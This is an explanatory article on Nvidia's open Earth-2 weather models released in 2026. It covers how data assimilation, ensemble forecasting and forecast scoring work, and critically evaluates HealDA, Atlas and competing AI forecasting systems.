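# Nvidia's Earth-2 open weather models of January 2026

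## What Nvidia released, and how weather forecasts are made

Earth-2 is Nvidia's collection of AI models and software for forecasting weather and climate. Nvidia is an American company best known for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. On 26 January 2026, at the American Meteorological Society's annual meeting in Houston, it announced three new weather models for the collection. All three are open, meaning that anyone may download and run the trained networks.

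Earth-2 Medium Range predicts more than 70 weather variables, such as temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, across the globe up to 15 days ahead. Earth-2 Nowcasting predicts storms over the next few hours, at a scale of kilometres. Earth-2 Global Data Assimilation turns recent readings from satellites, balloons and weather stations into an estimate of the atmosphere at a single moment, which a forecast needs as its starting point. Nvidia's researchers call the designs behind these products Atlas (Medium Range), StormScope (Nowcasting) and HealDA (Global Data Assimilation), and the scientific papers use only those names.

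Nvidia presented the three, together with older components, as the first fully open set of AI tools to cover every stage of forecasting. Two of the older components are the models CorrDiff, which adds local detail to a coarse forecast, and FourCastNet 3, a second global model built for speed. In a post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Nvidia (2026) also listed cBottle and DLESyM, which are used for climate work and forecasts beyond two weeks. The collection has two software packages, Earth2Studio for running the models and PhysicsNeMo for training them. It also includes open models from Microsoft, Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre whose forecasts are the usual standard of comparison.

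Nvidia released two of the three new models, Atlas and StormScope, on Hugging Face and GitHub on the day of the announcement, and promised the third, HealDA, for later in the year. HealDA arrived on Hugging Face on 16 March 2026, according to its documentation in Nvidia's *Earth-2 Checkpoints* (2026). For the first seven weeks, anyone who wanted to run Atlas on today's weather had to get the starting point elsewhere, in practice from a weather agency. The first StormScope covered only the contiguous United States. A version for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which uses images from the Meteosat weather satellites, followed on 27 July 2026, according to Nvidia's *PhysicsNeMo Checkpoints* (2026).

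### Earth-2 before 2026

Earth-2 was originally the name of a supercomputer that Nvidia planned to build. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, introduced it in a keynote on 9 November 2021 (HPCwire, 2021). It would run a "digital twin" of the planet, a simulation detailed enough to show how the climate of a particular region would change over decades. Nvidia's *Who'll Stop the Rain?* credits the inspiration to scientists in Europe, who were already working towards such twins at a resolution of one kilometre. By March 2024 Earth-2 had become a cloud service that let customers use AI models running on Nvidia's computers. Among them was the first CorrDiff, which Geo Week News' *NVIDIA Announces Earth Climate Digital Twin* (2024) describes as producing images 12.5 times finer than current numerical models. Nvidia's research pages date the research models that followed: StormCast, a regional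 weather model, in August 2024; a CorrDiff for the United States in February 2025; cBottle, which generates realistic states of the global atmosphere at kilometre scale, in June; DLESyM, which couples atmosphere and ocean for forecasts of several months, in July; and work on very large ensembles in September. The three new models released in January 2026 deal with weather over hours to two weeks, rather than climate over decades as first planned, and users can run them on their own hardware.

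### From observations to a forecast

Any forecast begins with measurements. Surface stations, buoys, aircraft and weather balloons measure temperature, humidity, pressure and wind directly, but only at their own locations. Satellites cover much of the rest, but many of their instruments measure radiation, from which temperature and humidity must be inferred. There are many readings (HealDA takes in about ten million from a 24-hour window), but they still leave gaps. They come from different times and places, and each contains some error.

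Data assimilation combines them into one complete estimate of the atmosphere. Weather agencies usually begin with a short forecast they made a few hours earlier, compare it with the new readings, and correct it, giving more weight to whichever source they expect to be more accurate at each point. Meteorologists call the result the analysis. They also call it the initial condition, because a forecast starts from it. Since the forecasting model supplies the first guess, its errors carry over into the analysis. ECMWF points out that the two sources of forecast error, errors in the initial condition and errors in the model, are therefore not independent.

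The next step is the forecast itself. In numerical weather prediction, the physics-based method that agencies have used for decades, a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture between them. Each solution moves the state forward by a few minutes, and the computer repeats the step until it has covered the whole period. For anything smaller than a box, it uses approximate rules instead of the equations. This affects thunderstorm forecasts most. Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026) note in the StormScope paper, *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, that physics models rely on such approximations for rain, hail and lightning, and that storms in these models typically take tens of minutes to develop properly after a run starts. That is too long for a forecaster who has to issue a warning for the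 next half hour.

A single forecast doesn't show how far to trust it, so agencies run many. ECMWF has done so since 1992. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, its ensemble consists of 51 forecasts, or members. A control member starts from the best available data, and the other 50 start from slightly altered conditions and use a slightly altered model. If 40 of the 51 bring heavy rain to a town on Thursday, the forecaster can reasonably put the chance at about 80 per cent. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* explains that the alterations make each of the 50 a little less accurate than the control on average, but the control alone can't show how uncertain it is. Most AI papers try to beat this ensemble, known as the IFS ENS. According to ECMWF (2022), it has a grid spacing of 9 km and a range of 15 days.

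The last stage, called downscaling, adds local detail. Many AI models work on a grid of a quarter of a degree, about 28 km at the equator, and a box of that size can contain a city, nearby hills and part of the sea. Agencies traditionally run a second physics model on a finer grid over their own region, using the global forecast for the conditions at its edges. CorrDiff does a similar job by learning from past examples how fine detail relates to coarse patterns.

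HealDA, Atlas and CorrDiff each replace one step of this process, while StormScope bypasses most of it. As Pathak and colleagues describe it, StormScope starts from satellite, radar and lightning observations and predicts what the same instruments will observe next, without needing an analysis or a physics model. This differs from Nvidia's announcement, where the description of turning country-scale forecasts into kilometre-scale ones sounds like downscaling.

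### Why errors grow

No analysis is exactly right, and the atmosphere amplifies small errors. A depression placed 50 km too far west in today's analysis may lead to a completely different weather pattern in the forecast for next week.

How fast this happens depends on what one measures. Forecasters often follow Z500, the geopotential at the level where the pressure is 500 hPa, roughly five and a half kilometres up, because its highs and lows steer the weather below. (Geopotential is height multiplied by gravity, so dividing it by ten gives the approximate height in metres.) *HealDA* (2026), the paper on Nvidia's data assimilation model, gives the Z500 error of the IFS ENS in 2022 as 26 m²/s² at the start, 47 after one day and 280 after five. The error therefore nearly doubles in the first day, then grows almost sixfold over the next four, doubling about every 37 hours.

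Errors also grow in AI forecasts. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates doubling times of 33 to 37 hours for several AI models, and between 1.5 and 2.3 days by a second method, in line with the classical figures for physics models. The growth slows after about day eight because the error is approaching the natural variability of the weather. A forecast with an error that large is no more useful than the long-term average for the date. If errors double every day and a half, halving the error in the initial condition extends the useful forecast by about a day and a half.

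The belief that useful forecasts end at about two weeks rests on the same arithmetic. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes this limit, which it traces to work from 1966 in which errors in an early global model doubled every five days. The researchers adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI model from Google, to make its forecasts as accurate as possible, and found improvements well past two weeks. The adjusted conditions also helped a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, but by less, which suggests that some of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's own biases. The result concerns how predictable the atmosphere is and doesn't directly help forecasters, because they could only make the adjustment after the weather had happened.

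Thunderstorms are far less predictable. Pathak and colleagues write that a single storm cell can form or die within 15 minutes and that small errors grow with each cycle, so exactly where the rain will fall is predictable for a few hours at most.

### How an AI model learns the weather

An AI weather model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and contains no equations of motion. Training it requires a long, complete and consistent record, and almost everybody uses ERA5. ECMWF made ERA5 by running decades of old observations through one modern data assimilation system. It gives hourly values on a grid of about 30 km, with 137 levels from the ground upwards. In the Atlas paper, *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) used 75 ERA5 variables at six-hour intervals. They trained on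 data from 1980 to 2019, about 58,000 snapshots of the globe, and kept 2020 for testing.

ERA5 is still an estimate, and a physics model helped to produce it. A network that learns from an analysis will reproduce its biases. *WeatherNext 3*, Google DeepMind's latest weather model, also learns from satellite data and station readings to reduce this problem. Most AI models also start their forecasts from an agency's analysis, so they depend on the physics-based system for both their training data and their starting conditions.

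Atlas forecasts step by step, much as a physics model does, but with longer steps. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the change over the next six hours. Adding that change to the present state gives a new state, which becomes input for the next step. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast. After the first step, the network is working from its own output, which differs slightly from the data it was trained on. These differences can build up until the forecast becomes unrealistic, and much of the work in building such models goes into preventing this.

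All three new Nvidia models use a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. A transformer cuts its input into pieces. Atlas divides the world map into 10,920 small rectangles, much as a chatbot divides text into fragments of words, and converts each rectangle into a long list of numbers. In every layer, the network calculates how relevant the other pieces are to each piece and mixes in their numbers accordingly. This operation, called attention, allows a pressure pattern over the Pacific to directly influence the forecast for North America. Training determines what counts as relevant, so nobody has to write a rule for such connections.

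Uncertainty is also a problem. Suppose a front is equally likely to reach a city at six in the morning or at noon. A network trained to minimize its average squared error will predict something in between, a weak and blurred front that matches neither outcome. Over many steps the whole map blurs, and the extremes that people most want to know about disappear first.

A diffusion model avoids the blur by producing one possible outcome at a time. In training, researchers take a real next state from the record, add random noise to it, and train the network to recover the original using the current weather as a guide. To make a forecast, they start with pure noise, and the network removes it gradually until a realistic next state is left. Different noise leads to a different state, with the front arriving at six o'clock in one and at noon in another, so 50 runs give an ensemble of 50 members.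 *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, applied the method to global forecasts. It beat the IFS ENS on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 measures and became the benchmark for later AI models. Diffusion is slow because each forecast step takes many passes through the network. A faster method feeds random numbers into the network once per step and trains it directly on an ensemble score. Kossaifi and colleagues built Atlas in three versions, one with diffusion, one with a close relative of it and one with this faster method.

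### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure in these papers is the root mean square error, or RMSE. To compute it, researchers square the difference between forecast and truth at every point on the map, average the squares, and take the square root. The average gives less weight to points near the poles, where the grid lines crowd together. Squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones. For an ensemble, researchers usually compute the RMSE of the mean of all members. This is a fair test of the ensemble's best single guess, but it doesn't measure anything else about the ensemble, including whether any member looks like real weather.

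The continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, judges the members as a group. It is the average distance between the members and the observation, minus half the average distance between the members themselves. Lower is better. For $M$ members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and an observation $y$, the ordinary version is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}|x_m - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m,m'}|x_m - x_{m'}|$$

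Suppose three members predict 18, 21 and 24 degrees, and the thermometer then shows 20. The members miss by 2, 1 and 4 degrees, an average of 2.33. The second term uses the differences between all nine ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. These differences add up to 24, and dividing by $2 \times 9$ gives 1.33. The CRPS is therefore 2.33 − 1.33 = 1.0 degree. With a single member, the second term is zero and the CRPS is just the size of the miss, so an ensemble and a single forecast can be compared on the same scale.

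The ordinary version underestimates how widely the members of a small ensemble differ. Here, three of the nine comparisons are between a member and itself, so their difference is always zero. The "fair" version leaves those three out by replacing $M^2$ with $M(M-1)$. The second term becomes 24 divided by 12, or 2, and the score drops to 0.33.

A second, narrower ensemble of 20, 21 and 22 degrees, with the same observation of 20, has an ordinary score of 0.56, far better than the first ensemble's 1.0, but the same fair score of 0.33. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) warns that the ordinary formula favours models with lower spread because it rewards narrowness in itself. A network trained on the ordinary score with only a few members learns to make overconfident forecasts.

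Kossaifi and colleagues score Atlas with the fair version. (Their printed formula omits the factor of one half, which is correct only if the sum counts each pair once. Counting each pair twice gives −1.67 for the example above, and a CRPS cannot be negative.) The fair version assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) explains. WeatherNext 3 breaks that assumption by combining several separately trained networks, so its developers report the ordinary version. The choice makes little difference to the comparisons that matter here, because the ordinary formula misses less than 2 per cent of the spread term with the 56 members that Kossaifi and colleagues use, compared with a third when there are only three members. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) also describes the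 gap as small at around 50 members.

A more serious limitation is that researchers normally compute the CRPS at each point separately and then average the results. An ensemble can have the right range of values at every point and still produce unrealistic maps, with rain scattered in specks where there should be a band. Kossaifi and colleagues raise this problem, and the WeatherNext 3 team responds by also scoring averages and maxima over larger areas of the map.

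The third measure, the spread-skill ratio, compares an ensemble's uncertainty with its actual errors. It divides the typical spread of the members around their mean by the RMSE of that mean, with a small correction for the number of members. A ratio of 1 means that the spread matches the error. Below 1, the members are too close together, and a forecaster who relies on them will be too confident; above 1, they are too spread out. The ratio is meaningful only over many forecasts. In the temperature example, the spread is 3 degrees and the mean is off by 1, but a single forecast cannot show that the ensemble's spread was generally too wide.

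All of these scores compare forecasts with a stand-in for the truth, which for global models is usually ERA5. This gives some advantage to models that are trained on ERA5 and start their forecasts from it. The IFS ENS starts from a different analysis, and its error of 26 at the start of the forecast is largely the difference between that analysis and ERA5. The effect is strongest in the first day or two and fades as real forecast errors grow.

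### The models side by side

The table lists the three new models and the two older ones that Nvidia featured in the announcement. HealDA and CorrDiff have no time step because each works on one moment at a time.

| Model | Input | Output | Grid | Time step | Forecast range | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas (Earth-2 Medium Range) | Two global states, six hours apart | Global state, 75 variables | 0.25°, about 28 km | 6 hours | 15 days | 26 January 2026 |
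| StormScope (Earth-2 Nowcasting) | One hour of satellite, radar and lightning observations | The same kinds of observation, later | 3 km, contiguous United States | 10 minutes | 6 hours in the announcement, 3 hours in the main published tests | 26 January 2026 |
| HealDA (Earth-2 Global Data Assimilation) | 24 hours of observations | Global state, 74 variables | About 1°, or 100 km | None | None (estimates a single moment) | 16 March 2026 |
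| CorrDiff | Coarse forecast | Detailed regional forecast | About 2 km in the 2024 version | None | Same as the coarse forecast | Announced March 2024 |
| FourCastNet 3 | Global state | Global state | 0.25°, about 28 km | 6 hours | 15 days and beyond | Before January 2026 |

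## Estimating the current state of the atmosphere from observations

FourCastNet 3 can produce a 10-day forecast in under a minute on a single GPU, but it needs to start from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ERA5 can't provide one for today's weather because ECMWF releases a preliminary version about five days late and the final version after two to three months, according to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026). AI models have therefore mostly started from analyses from ECMWF or NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

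ECMWF uses a method called 4D-Var, both for its daily forecasts and for ERA5. The method looks for the state of the atmosphere at the beginning of a time window (12 hours in ERA5) from which the physics model best reproduces the observations from that window, without straying too far from the previous forecast. Written out, it minimizes

$$J(x) = (x-x_b)^{T}B^{-1}(x-x_b) + \sum_t \big(y_t-H(x_t)\big)^{T}R^{-1}\big(y_t-H(x_t)\big)$$

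Here $x$ is the state at the start of the window, and $x_b$ is the previous forecast for that moment, which meteorologists call the background. The observations at time $t$ are $y_t$, and $x_t$ is the state the physics model reaches by then from $x$. The function $H$ calculates what the instruments would measure in that state. $B$ and $R$ describe the expected errors of the background and of the observations.

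Suppose the background temperature at one point is 12 degrees with a typical error of 1, and a thermometer there reads 15 with a typical error of 2. The best estimate is the $x$ that minimizes $(x-12)^2 + (x-15)^2/4$, which is 12.6 degrees. A real analysis has many millions of unknowns, and the computer must rerun a version of the physics model through the window to test each improvement. $B$ also changes with the weather, so ECMWF estimates it by repeating the whole assimilation several times with small alterations and measuring how far the results differ.

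These repeats are the part that takes the most computing time. *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS* (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018) lists the computing time used by each component as of July 2018. The ensemble of 25 analyses took an hour and two minutes on 1,820 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer), and ECMWF ran it twice a day. Assimilation as a whole, which also includes the main analysis and the short forecasts that support it, used a little over 40 per cent of the listed computing time. The totals printed for two of the analyses are lower than their run times and node counts imply, and recalculating them raises the share to about half. ECMWF has since refined its forecast ensemble from an 18 km grid to 9 km, so the absolute figures are out of date.

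When a neural network makes the forecast, assimilation takes up almost all of the computation. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) says that AI might replace both the ensemble that estimates $B$ and the repeated search for the minimum.

### How HealDA makes an analysis

*HealDA*, by Aayush Gupta and colleagues at Nvidia, NOAA and the MITRE Corporation, describes a network that estimates the global state of the atmosphere from observations in a single pass, without a physics model or a search.

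For an analysis at noon, HealDA uses about ten million numbers from observations made between 3 p.m. the previous day and 3 p.m. that day. Many come from microwave sounders, satellite instruments that measure radiation from oxygen and water vapour. This radiation carries information about temperature and humidity at different heights. Microwaves pass through most cloud, and the data volume is modest. Gupta and colleagues left out infrared sounders, which weather agencies also use. The other inputs are readings from surface stations, buoys, aircraft and balloons, winds inferred from satellite images and radar, and radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites.

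Every number counts as a separate observation, so a sounder with five frequencies contributes five for each spot. A check first removes impossible values, such as winds above 100 metres per second. Each remaining observation comes with its time, position, height or pressure and, for satellites, viewing angle. A small network, called an encoder, converts the reading and these details into 32 numbers. There are five encoders, one for each of the four types of microwave sounder and one for everything else. Including the time lets the network learn to treat older readings differently from recent ones.

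HealDA next places the irregularly scattered observations on a global grid of 49,152 equal-area cells, each about 100 km across. (The grid, called HEALPix, has 12 large faces of 64 × 64 cells each and avoids crowding cells near the poles.) Within each cell, HealDA averages the encoded observations from the same satellite and channel. A cell without observations gets zeros and a flag, so that the network can distinguish a gap from a reading of zero. For each cell, another small network then condenses the data from each type of sensor into 512 numbers, and HealDA adds up the results for the five types.

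The resulting map is complete but has much more data over Europe than over the Southern Ocean. A transformer with 330 million parameters estimates the state of the atmosphere from this map. It combines the cells into 12,288 groups of four and passes them through 24 layers in which any group can influence any other. It then outputs 74 numbers for every cell: temperature, humidity, geopotential and two components of wind at 13 pressure levels, and nine surface variables, including sea temperature and sea ice.

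The network learned to estimate the ERA5 state for the same moment as the observations. Its training data starts in 2000, because earlier years have too few microwave soundings, and ends in 2021. Training took 8.3 days on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The trained network runs in 0.07 seconds on one H100, and loading and preparing the observations takes another 0.7 seconds.

Nvidia advertises this as "seconds on GPUs instead of hours on supercomputers", but the two systems produce different things. In an hour, ECMWF made 25 analyses on an 18 km grid from a wider range of instruments, whereas HealDA makes one on a 100 km grid from observations that NOAA has already processed. HealDA still needs far less computing time per analysis, at less than a second on a single GPU compared with about 75 node-hours for ECMWF's ensemble.

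### What the tests on 2022 found

Gupta and colleagues kept 2022 for testing and compared HealDA's analyses with ERA5. Their benchmark was the analysis from which ECMWF starts its high-resolution forecast. HealDA's error for Z500 was typically about 50 m²/s², roughly twice the 25 of ECMWF's analysis. Its errors for winds and temperatures in the upper atmosphere were 50 to 100 per cent larger than ECMWF's. Closer to the ground the errors were similar, though this makes HealDA look somewhat better than it is, because its maps are smoother and a smooth map avoids large misses.

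ECMWF's analysis has an advantage in this comparison, since it shares most of its observations and much of its software with ERA5. On the other hand, HealDA was trained only to reproduce ERA5. Gupta and colleagues had hoped that the model would come closer to ERA5 than ECMWF's separate analysis does, but *HealDA* acknowledges that it does not.

They then started existing AI models from HealDA's analyses without retraining them. FourCastNet 3 ran as a 16-member ensemble from 128 start times. Its errors grew almost in parallel with those of the same model started from ERA5, but reached the same size at most 12 to 18 hours earlier, so a two-day forecast from HealDA was about as good as a two-and-a-half-day forecast from ERA5. Microsoft's Aurora lost about 12 hours, and FengWu, a Chinese model, lost 18 to 24. Pangu-Weather became unstable in the first few steps, but it did the same with ERA5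 data on the coarse grid, so the cause was probably the resolution rather than HealDA.

Against the IFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 with HealDA lost less than 24 hours. A short sum gives nearly the same figure. Averaged over 2022, HealDA's Z500 error was 46.6, and the error of the IFS ENS at the start of its forecasts was 26. If errors double every day, the time needed to grow from one to the other is

$$\log_2\frac{46.6}{26} \approx 0.84\ \text{days} \approx 20\ \text{hours}$$

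A forecast from HealDA starts with about as much error as ECMWF's forecast has after 24 hours. This estimate is rough because the figure of 26 probably understates ECMWF's true error.

The test results also depend on how long one waits for observations. An ERA5 state for midnight or noon uses observations from up to nine hours later, while one for 6 a.m. or 6 p.m. uses observations from at most three hours later. FourCastNet 3 gains three to six hours of lead time from the longer wait. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared ERA5 and HealDA only on forecasts starting at 6 a.m. or 6 p.m., when both use observations from up to three hours later. When they ran HealDA with no later observations, it lost about three hours of lead time, roughly the time saved by not waiting.

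### Is the start wrong, or just unfamiliar?

A forecast started from an AI analysis could be less accurate than one started from ERA5 because the analysis contains larger errors, or because the forecasting model handles it badly when it differs from the ERA5 states used in training. Gupta and colleagues favour the first explanation. If unfamiliar input were the problem, errors should grow faster in forecasts from HealDA, but between the second and third day they grew at the same rate as in forecasts from ERA5. FourCastNet 3 also restored the fine detail missing from HealDA's maps, until its forecasts had as much as those from ERA5.

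Seo and colleagues, who include Noah Brenowitz of the HealDA team, put more weight on the forecast models' unfamiliarity with analyses other than ERA5. They started Aurora, FengWu, GraphCast, ECMWF's AIFS and FourCastNet 3 on 24 dates in 2023 from ERA5, from HealDA and from the physics-based analysis of NOAA's Global Forecast System (GFS). Like forecasts from HealDA, those from GFS were generally worse than those from ERA5, even though GFS is a mature operational system. They conclude that ERA5 suits these models better but is not necessarily closer to the truth. If so, forecasts from any analysis other than ERA5 would have some of the loss of accuracy seen with HealDA.

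Their remedy is to adjust the starting state for each forecast. They take the analysis from six hours earlier, add a small correction, run the AI model forward, and compare the result with real observations at the start time and six hours after it. They refine the correction over 100 rounds and leave the model unchanged. Forecasts from the adjusted HealDA and GFS states came much closer to those from ERA5. This doesn't show which explanation is right, since the adjustment would help under either one, and part of the gain comes from six extra hours of observations that a live forecast wouldn't have. Still, it suggests that an agency could improve HealDA's output without retraining anything.

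### Too few days to learn from

HealDA's errors are concentrated in the upper troposphere and in large patterns about 1,000 km across, the size of ordinary highs and depressions. These patterns matter most for the forecast because they drive error growth. To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues compared errors in 2022 with errors in 2021, which was in the training data. The errors were similar at small scales, but at large scales they were far lower in 2021. This is a clear sign of overfitting, meaning that the network had partly memorized the training years instead of learning how observations relate to the weather.

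The HealDA paper explains the risk of memorization by counting independent training examples. Weather systems move at up to about 50 metres per second, or some 1,000 km in six hours. A network that forecasts six hours ahead can therefore treat each 1,000 km square of the map as a nearly separate example, and the globe has about 500 of them. An analysis has to combine scattered readings from the whole globe, so an entire map counts as roughly one example. Maps from the same day are much alike, so twenty years of data provide only about 7,300 distinct examples. HealDA went through its training data more than 300 times, which gave it many chances to memorize them.

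More training data would be the obvious way to reduce overfitting. *HealDA* cites ACE, an AI climate model that overfitted when trained on 10 simulated years but much less when trained on 100. Real observations are harder to extend because satellite data are sparser before 2000. Another option is to give the network a background forecast, as physics-based systems have, so that it only has to learn corrections. Gupta and colleagues tried this and improved the analysis by about 10 per cent after considerable tuning, but dropped it because they judged the gain not worth the added complexity.

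Because HealDA has no background, it also retains no information from before its 24-hour window. A physics-based system carries earlier information forward in its forecast, so losing a satellite's data does limited damage for a while. The 2022 data contain several gaps in the microwave soundings, some lasting a month (probably because of a mistake in the published archive, not a failure in orbit). HealDA was fairly robust to these gaps, even though they removed some of its main instruments. Errors rose by 5 to 10 per cent for most variables, with larger swings in Z500 and sharp peaks in humidity at 700 hPa.

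HealDA's lack of any measure of uncertainty is a bigger limitation. All members of an ensemble based on HealDA start from the same analysis, unlike those of the IFS ENS, and diverge only because FourCastNet 3 or Atlas adds randomness during the forecast. The members are therefore too close together in the first days, when the starting error matters most.

Generative models could in principle help, because they can produce many plausible states that fit the same observations. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes how researchers used one to make kilometre-scale surface maps from station readings. Gupta and colleagues note that the global versions have so far worked only with artificial observations. Such methods need an accurate calculation of what a satellite would measure in a given state, which is much harder than reading off a temperature at a weather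 station.

### HealDA and earlier AI systems

Several groups built AI assimilation systems before Nvidia. Aardvark, from the University of Cambridge and partners, FuXi Weather, from Shanghai, and XiChen, another Chinese system, all go from observations to a forecast of several days. Gupta and colleagues collected their Z500 errors against ERA5, in m²/s², reading them off published graphs where necessary:

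| System | Test period | At the start | After 1 day | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiChen | 2023 | 100 | 150 | 490 |
| FuXi Weather | 2023–24 | 80 | 100 | 390 |
| Aardvark | 2018 | 62 | 93 | 450 |
| HealDA with FourCastNet 3 | 2022 | 47 | 67 | 325 |
| HealDA with Atlas | 2022 | 47 | 66 | 308 |
| IFS ENS | 2022 | 26 | 47 | 280 |

HealDA has the smallest starting error of the AI systems by a good margin. The five-day column makes it look somewhat better than it is, because the figures for HealDA and the IFS ENS are for the mean of an ensemble, and averaging lowers the error at longer range. The figures for the three older systems are for single forecasts. The years and grids also differ.

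Huracan, Microsoft's ensemble system, is harder to compare with other systems because its developers reported its CRPS only against Huracan's own analyses, not against ERA5. Weather agencies normally score forecasts against their own analyses, and the World Meteorological Organization recommends this for physics models. For AI systems it can be misleading, because their analyses tend to be blurred. In the extreme case, a system that always gave the long-term average as both forecast and analysis would get a perfect CRPS of zero.

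Gupta and colleagues measured the effect by scoring three ensembles against HealDA's analyses instead of ERA5: the IFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 from ERA5 and FourCastNet 3 from HealDA. For humidity at 700 hPa, all three seemed to gain 12 to 24 hours of lead time, although none of the forecasts had changed. For Z500, which is smooth anyway, the scores hardly moved. Published differences between AI assimilation systems are often no larger than a day, so a change of reference can reverse their order. The table gives CRPS with both kinds of reference, for Z500 (in m²/s²) and for temperature two metres above the ground (in degrees):

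| System | Reference | Z500, day 1 | Z500, day 5 | Temperature, day 1 | Temperature, day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ENS | ERA5 | 23.9 | 115 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| HealDA with FourCastNet 3 | ERA5 | 36.4 | 138 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| HealDA with Atlas | ERA5 | 35.7 | 131 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| IFS ENS | Own analysis | 21.0 | 114 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| HealDA with FourCastNet 3 | Own analysis | 30.5 | 138 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
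| HealDA with Atlas | Own analysis | 29.8 | 131 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Huracan (2024) | Own analysis | 25 | 130 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Huracan scores better than either HealDA combination in every column, and better than the IFS ENS for temperature. The temperature result may be partly due to a smooth reference. Huracan's lead over HealDA in Z500 after one day is harder to dismiss, because blurring does little to improve that score, although Huracan's scores are for a different year.

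### The "most skillful" AI pipeline

HealDA with Atlas clearly beats Aardvark, FuXi Weather and XiChen on Z500, but it is hardly better than HealDA with the older FourCastNet 3. With Atlas, the Z500 score is 5 per cent lower (better) after five days, while the temperature scores are slightly worse. These results support a weaker claim than the one in Nvidia's announcement, repeated on its product page, that HealDA and Atlas together would give "the most skillful forecasting predictions produced by an open, entirely AI pipeline". The analysis seems to be the main limit with either forecast model.

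Both combinations also score worse than the IFS ENS almost everywhere. Against ERA5, the only exception in the table is FourCastNet 3's temperature score after one day. The word "open" in Nvidia's claim also excludes any closed system with better scores from the comparison. When Nvidia made the claim in January, HealDA was not yet available for anyone to check.

Calling HealDA "entirely AI" also needs qualification. It runs without a physics model, but physics models influenced both the inputs and the targets used to train it. The target is ERA5, a product of 4D-Var, and a network trained to reproduce ERA5 can't be expected to surpass it. The input observations come from NOAA's UFS Replay archive. According to Nvidia's documentation, NOAA's assimilation software had already thinned them to a spacing of one degree.

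Some of the inputs relied more on physics-based forecasts than the researchers realized. Level 1 satellite data are what the instrument measured, such as radiation at a certain frequency, and Level 2 data are quantities derived from those measurements. Satellite winds are Level 2. Analysts get them by tracking clouds from one image to the next, and they need a short forecast to work out how high the clouds are. The original HealDA also used temperature and humidity values that came with the radio occultation data. Gupta and colleagues later found that these values were taken from NOAA's background forecast at the measurement locations, rather than derived from the satellite signals.

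So HealDA had been receiving parts of a physics-based forecast. Nvidia's web page for *HealDA* still describes it as using "no background forecast at runtime", a phrase the revised paper dropped. To measure the effect, the researchers removed all Level 2 data. Without retraining, the Z500 error rose from 46.6 to 51.6. They then trained the network on Level 1 data alone for about a tenth of its original training time, and the error fell to 49.3. Forecasts from this version were 3 to 6 per cent worse than the original ones. Their Z500 score passed 100 earlier than that of forecasts started from ERA5, by 13 hours instead of the original 10.

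The main result holds even with the stricter inputs, as the starting error is still 20 per cent lower than Aardvark's and 38 per cent lower than FuXi Weather's. However, the documentation for the version Nvidia released in March still lists the derived temperature and humidity profiles as inputs, so running that version without them would probably lead to the larger loss.

### Rivals in 2026 and live use

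The strongest challenge to HealDA came one day after its release, from FuXiWeather2, the successor to FuXi Weather. FuXiWeather2 keeps the background forecast that Nvidia's team gave up. Every cycle, one network combines new observations with a six-hour forecast, and a second network uses the resulting analysis to make the next six-hour forecast. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FuXiWeather2*, trained both networks together through four consecutive cycles, so the networks learned to correct their accumulated errors. This may be why a background helped FuXiWeather2 more than it helped Gupta and colleagues. Xu, Sun and colleagues also trained on station, ship and balloon readings alongside ERA5, which allows the system to depart from ERA5 where the measurements differ from it.

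FuXiWeather2's analyses have a grid of 0.25°, four times finer than HealDA's. Xu and colleagues tested them against a year of commercial radio occultation data, starting in July 2023, that none of the compared systems had used. Below the 300 hPa level, about 9 km up, FuXiWeather2 had smaller errors than ERA5, GFS and ECMWF's high-resolution analysis. When compared with weather balloon data, ECMWF's analysis was still better higher up, possibly because it uses more observations there. Forecasts from FuXiWeather2 beat ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast on 91 per cent of measures. That forecast is easier to beat than the IFS ENS, so the figure isn't directly comparable with HealDA's. Independent observations are a better test than ERA5, and by that test an AI analysis has matched the physics-based ones in the lower atmosphere. Xu and colleagues have released a year of analyses.

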